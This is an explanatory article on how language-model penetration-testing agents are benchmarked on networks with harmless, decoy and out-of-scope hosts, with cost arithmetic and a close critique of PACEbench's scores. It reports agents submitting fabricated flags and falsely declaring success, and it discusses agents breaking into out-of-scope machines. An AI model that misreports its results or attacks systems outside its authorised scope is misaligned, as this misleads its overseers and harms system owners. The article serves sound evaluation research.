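# How language-model agents find and exploit vulnerable machines among harmless ones

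## What the agent has to do, and why harmless machines matter

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Human specialists have long done this by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also built automated testers on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 such systems that appeared between 2023 and 2025. Criminals can also use these tools to find weaknesses, so AI companies and government institutes run the same kind of test to judge how dangerous a new model might be.

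Most of these tests point the AI at a machine that the testers have deliberately made vulnerable. On a real network, an attacker first has to find any vulnerable machines among the harmless ones, with no labels to tell them apart. Finding these machines is a different task from attacking them, and a system could be good at one and poor at the other.

### The agent and the network

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that can also act. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before selecting the next one. To act, the model writes a "tool call", which is a request to use a tool such as a network scanner. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the output to the text that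 the model reads next. The loop repeats until the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit. The agent therefore works from the text still in its input and any notes that the surrounding software keeps.

A host is a machine on a network. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use the word more loosely, for a container. A container is an isolated package of software that shares a physical machine with others and has its own port, a number that directs network traffic to it. A service is a program that answers requests over the network, such as a website, a file server or a remote login. One host can run several services. A vulnerability is a flaw in a service, or in its setup, that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend.

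Publicly known flaws usually carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, the research corporation MITRE has maintained the list since 1999 and assigns the numbers along with a group of authorised vendors and researchers. A CVE number identifies a flaw in a product, but not every machine running that product has the flaw. If two hosts run the same wiki software, one in the flawed version and the other in the fixed version, only the first is vulnerable. Much of the difficulty with harmless machines arises because they can run the same product as a vulnerable one.

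An attack has two main parts, reconnaissance and exploitation, which alternate. Reconnaissance means finding out which hosts and services exist and which of them may be weak. MITRE's *Network Service Discovery* describes a central piece of this, listing the services that run on remote hosts. Exploitation means using a weakness to gain access or data that should be protected. Deng and colleagues describe how human testers search broadly over everything that might be open to attack, then follow the promising paths in depth, constantly deciding which to take up and which to drop.

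### How testers keep score

Testers need more proof that an attack worked than the agent's claim. The usual proof is a flag, a secret string that only a successful attacker should be able to read. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that mixes vulnerable and harmless hosts, generates a new flag for each challenge and places it in a file or a database entry. The agent must retrieve the flag and submit it. Many of the models tested submitted made-up flags, which the automatic check rejected.

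Every run also has a budget, a limit on the agent's steps, tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), money or time. Liu and colleagues allowed 80 steps for tasks with a single vulnerable host and 150 for everything else. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits tokens instead. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers an Anthropic model of April 2026, the limit was 2.5 million tokens for easier tasks, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for a simulated company network. A score is hard to interpret without its budget, because the budget affects the result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with computation, with no plateau, meaning that each multiplication of the budget by a fixed factor produced roughly the same further progress.

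Agents are also inconsistent from one run to the next, so testers often allow several attempts. Under Pass@k a task counts as solved if at least one of k independent attempts succeeds; Liu and colleagues use Pass@5. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@5 can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would score 83% under Pass@5, because 1 − 0.7⁵ is about 0.83. Pass@5 is a sensible measure for someone worried about an attacker with patience and money, but it measures judgement poorly, because an agent that wastes four runs on the wrong machine and succeeds on the fifth still gets full credit.

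### The presumption of guilt

The standard test of AI hacking is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), named after a kind of competition among human hackers. The agent receives a target, must find and exploit its weakness, and wins by submitting the flag.

Liu and colleagues object that such tests rest on a "presumption of guilt", because the agent effectively knows that its target is vulnerable. Deng and colleagues similarly note that CTF designers build challenges to be solvable, whereas a real system may contain no exploitable weakness.

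In a CTF, the agent never has to choose a target, and it learns less from failure. A right approach always exists, so a failed attack shows only that the agent has not found it yet, and the agent should keep trying until its budget runs out. On an ordinary network, a failed attack is also evidence that the host has no way in. An agent that never gives up is therefore well suited to a CTF but may use up its whole budget on the first patched machine it meets.

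Some tests let the agent assume that its target is vulnerable and also outline the attack. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against one machine with three services, all of them vulnerable. The instructions named the phases of the attack for each service. This was a reasonable way to measure how much an agent varies when nothing else does, but it can't show how agents select targets.

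Despite this objection, CTFs can still be difficult and informative. An agent in a CTF still has to find the flaw within the machine, and when it fails, the testers know that no neighbouring machine distracted it. AISI seems about right in saying that even expert-level CTFs test specific skills in isolation.

The objection is separate from the more common complaint that CTFs are now too easy for models. The evidence for that complaint is strong. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it ran from Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, in all ten trials, and said the benchmark was no longer sufficiently informative. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that publicly available Claude models solved each of its CTF challenges in under an hour,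 for less than $20 in total. By July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported an industry-wide search for replacements.

But in a harder CTF, the agent could still assume that its target is vulnerable. RAND and AISI both propose active defence as the remedy, meaning people or software that detect an attack and respond to it. This is different from adding harmless hosts, because a heavily defended network could consist entirely of vulnerable machines, while an undefended one could have almost none.

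### Three kinds of machine to leave alone

A harmless host is a patched, correctly configured machine with no intended way in. Liu and colleagues use up-to-date installations of common applications, such as the blogging software WordPress. Attacking a harmless host wastes the attacker's effort but has no other effect on the attacker. Harmless hosts test discrimination, the ability to tell a vulnerable machine from a secure one.

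Decoys are less passive. NIST defines a honeypot as a system or resource "designed to be attractive to potential crackers and intruders". A decoy can be a whole host, or a single file or password that someone has planted on a real one. An attacker who touches it loses time and also reveals that an attack is under way. The ability at stake is suspicion, the readiness to ask whether an easy opening is too easy. (The word honeypot needs some care. Erdem uses it for his target machine, which the agents were supposed to break into, so in the terms used here it was simply a vulnerable host.)

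An agent needs the restraint to leave out-of-scope hosts alone, even when they are easy to break into. Professional testers work under rules of engagement, which NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines as the guidelines and constraints for a security test, set before it starts. These rules authorize the test team to carry out certain activities and set the scope, which is the set of machines the team may attack. An agent that breaks into a machine outside that scope has failed, however skilfully it did so.

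These call for three different skills, so progress on one kind of machine is little evidence of progress on the others. An agent that is very good at telling vulnerable machines from harmless ones looks for signs of weakness, which a decoy displays on purpose. Such an agent will also quickly spot that an out-of-scope host is vulnerable, which gives it more opportunity to break the rules than a less skilled agent would have.

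A count of flags does not measure the three abilities separately either. Nie and colleagues point out that final success does not show whether an agent stayed within scope. AISI notes that its simulated networks impose no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. With a large budget and no penalties, an agent that attacks every machine it finds can score as well as one that chooses carefully.

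### One run on five machines

In an invented example of how a run can go wrong, an agent has 100 steps to collect as many flags as it can from a small network, with written instructions to leave host E alone.

| Host | What the agent could find there | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | A staff wiki, in a version that fixed an old flaw | Harmless |
| B | A booking website, in a version with a known CVE | Vulnerable, holds a flag |
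| C | A file server with a weak password | Vulnerable, holds a flag |
| D | A backup server with an inviting list of passwords | Decoy |
| E | A partner company's payroll site, with the same flaw as B | Out of scope |

The agent begins with a scan. The output runs to hundreds of lines, with the entry for C in the middle, and the agent's notes list only A, B, D and E. The agent has *missed a host*, so it will not win the flag on C, however skilfully it works later in the run. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) lists signals missed in long outputs among four recurring failures of VulnBot, an earlier penetration-testing system. An agent can also miss a host by attacking too soon. Deng and colleagues classified 200 failed runs and found that in 16% of them the agent committed to one path without enough reconnaissance and overlooked easier alternatives. In another 12%, the agent kept doing reconnaissance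 and never attacked.

Next the agent recalls that the wiki software on A once had a serious flaw, and it prepares an attack. This is a *false lead*. *MazeRunner* (2026) has a category for cases like this, where an agent has enough clues but still pursues a misidentified target or a flawed path. One or two attempts on A would not be a serious mistake, since trying is sometimes the only way to find out whether an attack works. But the agent makes 60 attempts, each slightly different from the last, and so *persists too long*. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes this pattern in several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents spent tens of minutes and on the order of 100,000 tokens on a single task that failed.

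With its budget shrinking, the agent turns to B and picks the right flaw, but makes a small mistake in the attack. The attempt fails, and this time the agent moves on at once. It has *stopped too early*. *MazeRunner* calls this premature abandonment, which means dropping a path the agent had correctly identified as viable. A and B looked similar to the agent. Both were plausible hosts with a known flaw in their software's history, and the first attempt on each failed. Because the agent should have given up on A but kept trying B, no fixed rule about when to quit works for both. The agent needs to estimate how likely an attack on each host is to succeed. Deng and colleagues argue that existing agents lack such an estimate. They report that adding one cut the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%, though they were testing their own system.

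On D the agent finds the passwords and a string that resembles a flag. It reports the string as a flag, declares the job complete and stops with 20 steps unused. It has *claimed a success it did not have*, and so has stopped early for a second time. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* that 8 of 13 open-source systems reported false flags on at least one challenge. Switching to stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, did not eliminate the problem. Agents also mistake success for failure. *Staying on the Attack Path* records cases in which VulnBot had already broken in, concluded that it had failed, and took a detour that roughly doubled the length of the run.

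The final score is zero flags. The agent might well have captured the flag on B if the testers had pointed it at B alone, because it would have had no other machine to try after its first attempt failed. The agent also never touched E, but we can't tell from the score whether it obeyed the instruction or never got that far.

Most of these errors also occur where there are no harmless hosts. Every service on Erdem's machine was vulnerable, yet one small model, qwen2.5-coder:14b, declared the task finished too early in 52 of 100 runs, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of steps in 23. A further 39 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4, ended because the provider's servers were overloaded, which an early draft of the study wrongly described as refusals by the model. To tell how much of a low score on a mixed network is due to the harmless hosts, one therefore has to compare it with the score on the same network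 without them.

Lists of failures also go out of date quickly. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared an older penetration-testing system with a newer autonomous agent on two practice machines. The older system failed all three of its trials. The newer one succeeded in every trial the study included, typically in under half an hour, so it left no failures to analyse. But each machine was a single target built for people to break into, so the newer agent never had to decide whether a machine was worth attacking.

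## What extra hosts cost an attacker in principle

Harmless hosts would add work for an attacker even if it made none of the errors in the five-machine example. It would still have to look at every host, and some harmless ones would resemble vulnerable ones closely enough to be worth attacking. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of extra work. Without that figure, we can't tell whether an agent with a low score on a large network judged badly or did as well as anyone could.

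### How many leads are real

On a large network, a sensible attacker screens every host cheaply and then spends serious effort only on a shortlist of hosts that look weak. Let p be the share of hosts that are vulnerable, s the share of vulnerable hosts that the screening catches, and f the share of harmless hosts that it shortlists by mistake. A fraction sp of all hosts is then both vulnerable and on the shortlist, and a fraction f(1 − p) is harmless and on the shortlist, so

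share of the shortlist that is vulnerable = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The table compares two networks with ten vulnerable hosts each, assuming that s is 90%, f is 2%, screening a host costs $0.0025, and attacking one costs $0.50. The values of s and f are not measurements of any agent.

| | 20 hosts | 1,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable hosts on the shortlist | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless hosts on the shortlist | 0.2 | 19.8 |
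| Share of the shortlist that is vulnerable | 98% | 31% |
| Total cost of screening | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| Total cost of attempts | $4.60 | $14.40 |
| Cost per real target | $0.52 | $1.88 |

The screening is equally accurate in both columns. But the larger network has 99 harmless hosts for every vulnerable one, so a 2% error rate produces more than twice as many false leads as real ones.

Security researchers know this as the base-rate problem, usually from the defender's side. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people with a wrong result far outnumber the sick. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which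 come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion, about two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

When vulnerable hosts are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. On the 1,000-host network, catching all ten vulnerable hosts instead of nine would raise the share of shortlisted hosts that are vulnerable from 31% to 34%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise it to 48%.

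### What the false leads cost

With c for the cost of screening a host and a for the cost of an attempt,

cost per real target = c / (sp) + a × (1 + f(1 − p) / (sp)).

A "real target" here is a vulnerable host that the agent attacks, whether or not the attack succeeds. If half of these attacks succeed, the cost per success is twice the cost per real target.

The two prices are rounded from figures in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that 1,000 non-vulnerable machines would add only $2 to $3 to the cost of an attack. That estimate includes scans but not false leads. In the example above, the 980 extra harmless hosts add $2.45 in screening and $9.80 in wasted attempts.

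Even so, a network 50 times larger raises the cost per vulnerable host less than fourfold. An attacker who skipped the screening and attacked all 1,000 hosts would pay $50 per vulnerable host. Good screening therefore avoids most of the added cost, though the result is sensitive to f. If f were 20%, the cost per vulnerable host would be almost $12.

An attacker can also choose how strictly to screen targets. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, analyzed this choice for fraudsters, who also lose money on targets that yield nothing. In his model, the attacker scores each target and attacks those above a threshold. A higher threshold excludes more false leads but also more real targets.

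In one of his examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker ranks a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. When 1 target in 10 is viable, the most profitable threshold leads the attacker to attack 82% of the viable targets and 18% of the others. When 1 in 100 is viable, those shares fall to 34% and 1.3%, even though the attacker can tell the two apart just as well. An agent that skips most of the vulnerable hosts on a large network may therefore be choosing well, at least if attempts are expensive.

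### How often scanners are wrong

The 2% figure for f has the least evidence behind it of any number in the example, because studies of vulnerability scanners rarely measure f. Most report the share of a scanner's warnings that were false, which also depends on p. Suppose half the hosts on a shortlist are harmless and s is 90%. Then f is about 0.9% if 1 in 100 of all the hosts scanned is vulnerable, but 90% if half of them are.

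The reported shares vary widely. According to The Register (2016), staff at the security firm NCC Group checked all the results from scans of companies by hand, and even the best result contained around 50% false positives. *A Performance Assessment of Free-to-Use Vulnerability Scanners* (Araújo, Pinto and Pinto, 2021) compared scanners on two deliberately vulnerable machines. The share of warnings that were true ranged from 50% for Nexpose to 100% for OpenVAS on one of the machines, but the test covered only a few dozen severe weaknesses. The study also scanned two fully updated machines, which could have given a rough first estimate of f, but left them out of this part of the analysis.

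Studies of software scanners, which inspect programs instead of networks, suggest why the figures vary so much. In *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that connect AI models to outside tools, a rater checked 294 warnings by hand. 79% to 93% of warnings were right where a narrow textual pattern settled the question, but only 17% to 24% were right where the answer depended on how the program later used a value. *CAPE* (2026) found that 43.3% of 6,138 reported CVEs in 30 software projects were in code that the finished application could not reach, with the share ranging from zero in some projects to 76% in another. Using a single value of f for all weaknesses and networks is therefore a considerable simplification.

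An outside attacker probably does worse at scanning than a system's own administrator. A scanner that can't log in to a machine has only the limited information it can get by probing services anonymously, according to documentation from the network equipment maker Juniper. In *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) tested seven scanners on a network of 28 hosts and judged them usable as long as they had login details. Errors also add up across the checks run on each host. If a scanner runs 100 independent checks, each with a 0.1% chance of a false warning, about 10% of harmless hosts will receive at least one.

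One experiment gives both rates, though for reported weaknesses rather than whole hosts. In *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation*, Holm and Rodhe (2020) ran automated attacks on machines in a cyber range, an isolated simulated network for attack and defence exercises, and trained a classifier to predict which attacks would work. It recognised 68.4% of the exploitable weaknesses and wrongly accepted 0.7% of the rest. Fewer than 4% of the weaknesses were exploitable, and about 80% of those the classifier accepted were exploitable. According to the formula, that 80% would fall to about 50% for the same classifier if only 1% of the weaknesses were exploitable.

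### When to give up on a host

After a failed attack, the agent has to decide whether to try the same host again, and one failure is weak evidence that the host is harmless. Holm and Rodhe used scripts to make 5,839 attempts on weaknesses that a scanner had reported, and 185 (3.2%) succeeded. They think false warnings from the scanner caused some of the failures. But the scripts also left most settings at their defaults and, where an exploit could not identify the right configuration itself, tried each configuration in turn, so many attempts would have failed even on a vulnerable machine. One exploit worked in 40 of 53 attempts and another in 33 of 236. An agent that adapts its attack to the machine should do better than these scripts, but its failures would still be ambiguous.

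Let v be the chance that a host is vulnerable before the first attempt, and q the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it is. After n independent failures, the chance that the host is vulnerable is

v(1 − q)^n / (v(1 − q)^n + 1 − v).

If q is 30%, five failures on the 20-host network lower the chance that a shortlisted host is vulnerable from 98% to 88%. On the 1,000-host network, the same five failures lower it from 31% to 7%. The agent should therefore keep trying a host for much longer on the small network.

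If attempts were independent and switching hosts took no extra work, the agent should move on after every failure and return to a host only after trying the others. An untried host with the same starting odds is a better prospect than one where an attack has just failed. In practice, there are good reasons to stay longer, because a failed attempt can reveal something about the host that improves the next one, and an agent that leaves may have to work out the details again when it returns. Neither reason justifies 60 nearly identical attacks, as in the five-machine example, because if the first fails for a reason that applies to them all, the rest will fail too.

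The agent usually doesn't know q either. A vulnerable host that the agent isn't skilled enough to exploit produces the same run of failures as a harmless one. Giving up is the right decision in both cases, but an observer who sees only the result can't tell whether the agent lacked judgement or hacking ability.

### When to give up on the network

Even an agent that always left each host at the right moment would have to decide when to end the whole search, usually without knowing how many hosts are vulnerable. On a small network, the length of the shortlist is a good clue to that number. With the assumed error rates, the 20-host network yields about nine shortlisted hosts if ten are vulnerable and usually none if all are harmless. The 1,000-host network yields about 29 if ten are vulnerable and 20 if none are. Chance alone typically moves that count by four or five, so the agent could easily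 mistake one situation for the other.

Herley describes the same problem for an attacker with a fixed budget. Suppose each attack costs $20, 1 in 1,000 succeeds, and the payoff is large enough to make attacking profitable on average. An attacker who starts with $10,000 has roughly a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. After 500 failures, the attacker has no good way to tell whether they were unlucky or overestimated how many targets were viable.

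Finding every vulnerable host is harder still. In both worked cases, the screening misses one vulnerable host in ten. To find it, the agent would have to attack the hosts it ruled out. Assuming that an attack on a vulnerable host always works, this would cost about $3 on average on the small network and about $243 on the large one, where the first nine vulnerable hosts cost less than $17 altogether. If there were no tenth vulnerable host, the agent would spend about twice as much and find nothing. A benchmark's budget, such as the step limit in PACEbench, often determines whether the agent can keep searching.

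### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that an agent screens the thousandth host as carefully as the first. If the agent overlooks entries in long scans, as in the five-machine example, s falls as the network grows and the cost rises faster than the formula predicts. A gap between the predicted and measured cost could therefore reveal a weakness in the agent that the formula does not explain.

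An attacker can save time by running copies of an agent in parallel. A hundred copies can screen 1,000 hosts in about the time that one copy needs for ten, but they don't save tokens or money. Extra hosts may therefore hardly matter under a time limit but matter a good deal under a token limit.

The model also treats hosts as unrelated. On a real network, several machines may share a password, so one success can open others with almost no further effort. Herley's calculations show how much a shared weakness helps an attacker. In the example where the attacker goes after 34% of viable targets, dividing those targets into 20 groups that each need a different attack reduces the figure to about 2%. This probably overstates the effect for an AI agent, because Herley treats each group as a separate campaign, while an agent can look for many weaknesses in a single scan.

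Harmless hosts can be useful to an attacker. A fully patched staff wiki might list the company's other servers, so time spent reading it would not be wasted. The model, however, counts everything spent on such a host as a loss.

On a network with active defenders, extra hosts may hinder an attacker mainly by raising the risk of discovery, which the prices of $0.0025 and $0.50 do not include. Holm and Rodhe note that an exploit attempt can alert the victim, and that a failed one sometimes crashes the target. Scanning can also attract attention. If screening each host carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending the attack, an agent would get through 20 hosts undetected 98% of the time, but through 1,000 only 37% of the time.

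## A controlled test with harmless services mixed in

Liu and colleagues from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions released PACEbench in October 2025. It contains environments with and without harmless hosts, so it could in principle show how much those hosts hinder an agent. The researchers concluded that harmless hosts "severely" degrade an agent's reconnaissance and targeting.

Scores fell when an agent faced several hosts instead of one. But only two of the seven tasks behind that result include harmless hosts, so the scores alone can't show that harmless hosts caused the drop.

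### How the test works

Liu and colleagues built 32 tasks from publicly known flaws in real web software. In 17 *single* tasks, the agent faces one vulnerable host. In seven *blended* tasks, it faces three to five hosts at once and doesn't know how many are vulnerable. In five *chained* tasks, it can reach some hosts only by first breaking into others. In three *defended* tasks, a web application firewall filters out suspicious traffic to the vulnerable host.

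The 17 flaws range widely in difficulty. Liu and colleagues took pass rates for 15 of them from an online training platform for human testers. The rates run from 30% to 87%, and the AI agents tended to do worse on the flaws that people found harder.

The blended tasks reuse these flaws in different combinations:

| Task | Vulnerable hosts | Harmless hosts | Flags | Steps per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
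| B1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| BK | 3 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| BN_1 to BN_5 | 3 in each | 0 | 3 in each | 50 |

In both B1 and BK, one harmless host runs WordPress and the other runs Gitea, a program for storing and sharing code. The five BN tasks contain only vulnerable hosts.

Each "host" is a container, so the agent has at most five applications to look at. The blended tasks are therefore a weak test of finding hosts on a network, though they can still test how an agent chooses among the hosts it has found. They also have relatively few harmless hosts. B1 has two for every vulnerable host and BK has fewer than one, compared with 99 on the 1,000-host network in the previous section.

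Most of the results come from PACEagent, which Liu and colleagues built for the benchmark. It divides an attack into reconnaissance, analysis and exploitation, and it gives the model command-line tools and Burp Suite, a professional tool for testing websites. When the record of a run grows long, a second language model condenses it. Liu and colleagues also ran one model in CAI, an existing general-purpose hacking agent, to compare the two designs.

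Both agents had the step limits and the five attempts per task mentioned earlier, and could end a run early by declaring it complete.

### What the models scored

Liu and colleagues tested seven models. The three with openly available weights did badly even on single tasks. Qwen3-32B solved two, DeepSeek-V3 one and DeepSeek-R1 none. None of the three captured a flag in a blended task. Liu and colleagues treat DeepSeek-R1's result as an outlier because the model responded extremely slowly. They suspect either a fault at the provider or a refusal to help with an attack.

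The other four models did better:

| Model | Single score | Single tasks solved, of 17 | Blended score | Blended flags captured, of 19 | Blended flags expected at the single-task rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.412 | 7 | 0.263 | 5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.353 | 6 | 0.263 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 5 | 0.210 | 4 | 5.6 |
| o4-mini | 0.294 | 5 | 0.158 | 3 | 5.6 |

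The counts of blended flags are inferred from the scores. The seven blended tasks hold 19 flags in total, and each blended score matches a whole number of flags out of 19. Neither a count of tasks solved out of seven nor an average of the share of flags captured in each task can produce a score of 0.263 or 0.158.

Together, the four models solved 34% of single tasks (23 of 68) and captured 22% of blended flags (17 of 76), a drop of roughly two or three flags per model. If every result were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The results are not independent, because the same flaws recur and several models may fail on the same ones, so this is only a rough guide. All four models did worse on the blended tasks, which suggests that the drop is real, though "severely" is a strong word for it.

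GPT-5-mini's results are unreliable because its reported total doesn't match its task scores. Liu and colleagues also give it 0.316 on chained tasks and a total of 0.185. The total weights single tasks at 0.2, blended and chained tasks at 0.3 each, and defended tasks, on which every model scored zero, at 0.2. With those weights, GPT-5-mini's scores add up to about 0.244, which would put it just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked first at 0.241.

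The most likely error is that 0.316, listed as a chained score, belongs in the blended column. It equals 6 out of 19, while the other chained scores are all counts out of 15 flags. With a blended score of 0.316 and a chained score of 0.067, the total is exactly 0.185.

A third-party summary of the version Liu and colleagues published in 2026 gives different scores again for GPT-5-mini: 0.353 on single tasks, 0.210 on blended tasks, 0.067 on chained tasks and 0.154 in total. These scores are at least consistent with one another. GPT-5-mini captured four, five or six blended flags, depending on which figure is right. That uncertainty is about as large as the drop the scores are supposed to show. The summary also adds results for the full GPT-5, which matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on single and blended tasks.

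All of these scores are now out of date. Liu and colleagues still conclude in their abstract, published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". But to save money, they tested some models that were not the strongest available even in 2025, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory also ran several of the same models on Cybench. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini each solved 22.5% of the Cybench tasks. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported a perfect score for Claude Mythos Preview.

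### Where the harmless hosts were

Of the 19 blended flags, 15 are in the BN tasks, where every host is vulnerable. Harmless hosts could therefore have caused a model to miss at most four flags, one in B1 and three in BK.

The published scores don't show how each model's flags were divided between these tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have missed all four flags in B1 and BK and captured 5 of the other 15. Its success rate would then be 33% without harmless hosts and zero with them, which would support the conclusion that they seriously hurt its performance. Or it might have captured all four and only 1 of the other 15, in which case the harmless hosts had no visible effect and something else caused its low score. Both cases give a blended score of 0.263.

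The flaws in B1 and BK are also easier than average. Weighted by flag, human testers' pass rate on them was 77%, compared with 62% for all single-task flaws with a known pass rate. An agent unaffected by harmless hosts should therefore have done somewhat better in B1 and BK than in the BN tasks, so equal scores in the two groups could hide a modest effect of the harmless hosts.

Liu and colleagues support their conclusion with an example. Several models could exploit a particular file-upload flaw on a single host, but none succeeded in the blended task BN_4, where they say the vulnerable host was among harmless ones. But their appendix lists three vulnerable hosts in BN_4 and no harmless ones, and their description of the benchmark also rules out harmless hosts in any BN task.

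If anything, the example shows that agents can lose a flag when no harmless host is present, and even that depends on what "succeed" means. The chart of results counts a blended task as complete only if the model captures all its flags, and capturing three flags in BN_4 is much harder than capturing one from a single host. If the models captured some but not all of the flags in BN_4, we can learn little from the comparison.

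A vulnerable host can also distract an agent from the other hosts. Human testers found the other two flaws in BN_4 harder than the file-upload flaw, with pass rates of 51% and 32% compared with 68%. An agent that started on one of the harder flaws and couldn't exploit it would have used up steps, as it would on a harmless host. The BN tasks may require some of the same judgement about when to move on, but they can't show what happens when a host has no way in.

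### Other reasons for the lower scores

Blended tasks differ from single tasks in several ways besides the presence of harmless hosts, most obviously in the step budget. An agent has 80 steps for the only host in a single task, but 150 for all the hosts in a blended one, or 50 per host in B1 and the BN tasks and 30 in BK. An agent that needed 60 steps to break into any vulnerable host would solve all the single tasks but capture at most two of the three flags in each BN task, even if it made no mistakes. In B1, an agent that dismissed the harmless hosts quickly would have almost the full 150 steps for its one flag. How much the limit mattered depends on how many runs reached it, which can't be determined from the scores.

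The scoring rule may have lowered the blended scores too. According to the summary of the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues count only the attempt that captured the most flags. An agent that captures a different flag in each of three attempts at a blended task gets credit for only one flag, while the same three successes on three single tasks would earn full credit.

The scoring rule could account for much of the drop. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding on any flaw, whatever the surroundings. Five attempts would then solve 41% of single tasks, which is what Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved. But on a task with three flags, the best of five attempts would capture only 31% of them on average. Across all the blended tasks, the expected score is 0.32, or six flags, and the model captured five. Under this assumption, the scoring rule explains about two of the three missing flags.

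The 10% figure is an assumption that makes the effect look large. Agents probably succeed almost every time on some flaws and almost never on others. In that case, the rule disadvantages an agent only slightly, because its best attempt will contain nearly every flag it can capture.

Longer runs also produce more text than some models can take in. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 could handle 64,000 tokens at once, and Qwen3-32B only 32,000. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Qwen models often exceeded these limits and stopped. They give this as the main reason the open models failed on blended and chained tasks. The same explanation would apply equally well if every host were vulnerable.

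The stronger models may have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash could handle a million tokens and o4-mini 128,000. Both solved five single tasks, but o4-mini captured one fewer flag on the blended ones, which may well be chance.

Refusals could have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o sometimes rejected requests and returned empty plans when words such as "attack" appeared often in the prompts or intermediate steps. Such words have more time to accumulate in a run against several hosts.

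Liu and colleagues' comparison of two agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more informative. PACEagent beat CAI by 0.18 on single tasks, 0.05 on blended tasks and 0.20 on chained tasks. Subtracting these gaps from PACEagent's scores gives CAI about 0.23 on single tasks and 0.21 on blended ones, which is four successes in each group. The same model therefore showed almost no drop from single to blended tasks when it ran in CAI instead of PACEagent.

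If several hosts at once seriously confused the model itself, CAI's score should have fallen too. Luck may have helped CAI, since one flag more or less would change the comparison. Repetition may also have helped, because the blended tasks use one fairly easy flaw three times and two others twice, which gives extra credit to an agent that can exploit them. Even so, the result suggests that PACEagent's drop depends partly on how the agent works, and not only on the model's ability to recognise a harmless host.

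PACEagent's small lead on blended tasks is also surprising. A separate reconnaissance phase should help most when the agent has several hosts to choose from, but this is where PACEagent gained least. It also used 28% more tokens than CAI. (Liu and colleagues put its overall gain at 65.2%, although the gaps they report for each group imply about 85%.)

### A matched pair inside the benchmark

Two of the blended tasks come much closer to a proper experiment. BN_1 has three vulnerable hosts, and BK has hosts with the same three flaws plus the two harmless ones. Both tasks have the same step limit and number of attempts. They are the only matched pair in PACEbench, meaning two environments that differ only in that one also contains harmless hosts.

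If a model captured three flags in BN_1 and one in BK, the harmless hosts would be the obvious explanation. The agent could have followed false leads on them or used up steps examining them. Either way, the drop would be a real effect of having harmless hosts on the network.

Liu and colleagues do not discuss this comparison. In their results chart, a task is green if the model captured every flag, orange if it captured some and red if it captured none. They say green cells appear almost only in the single tasks, so for most models BK and BN_1 will both be orange or red. An orange cell can mean either one flag or two, so a model could capture half as many flags when harmless hosts were added and still have the same colour in both tasks.

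Exact counts would help only a little, because the four stronger models had just 12 chances to capture a flag in each task. If harmless hosts cut the success rate from 50% to 33%, the models would capture two fewer flags on average, and chance alone would typically shift the difference by about that much. The three flaws are also a small and fairly easy sample. Liu and colleagues have released their code, so another group could run both tasks many more times and record every flag.

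B1 almost forms a second pair with one of the single tasks. Both use the same database flaw, but the agent gets 150 steps in B1 and only 80 in the single task. If a model regularly solved the single task and failed B1, the harmless hosts would therefore be a much more likely explanation than a shortage of steps.

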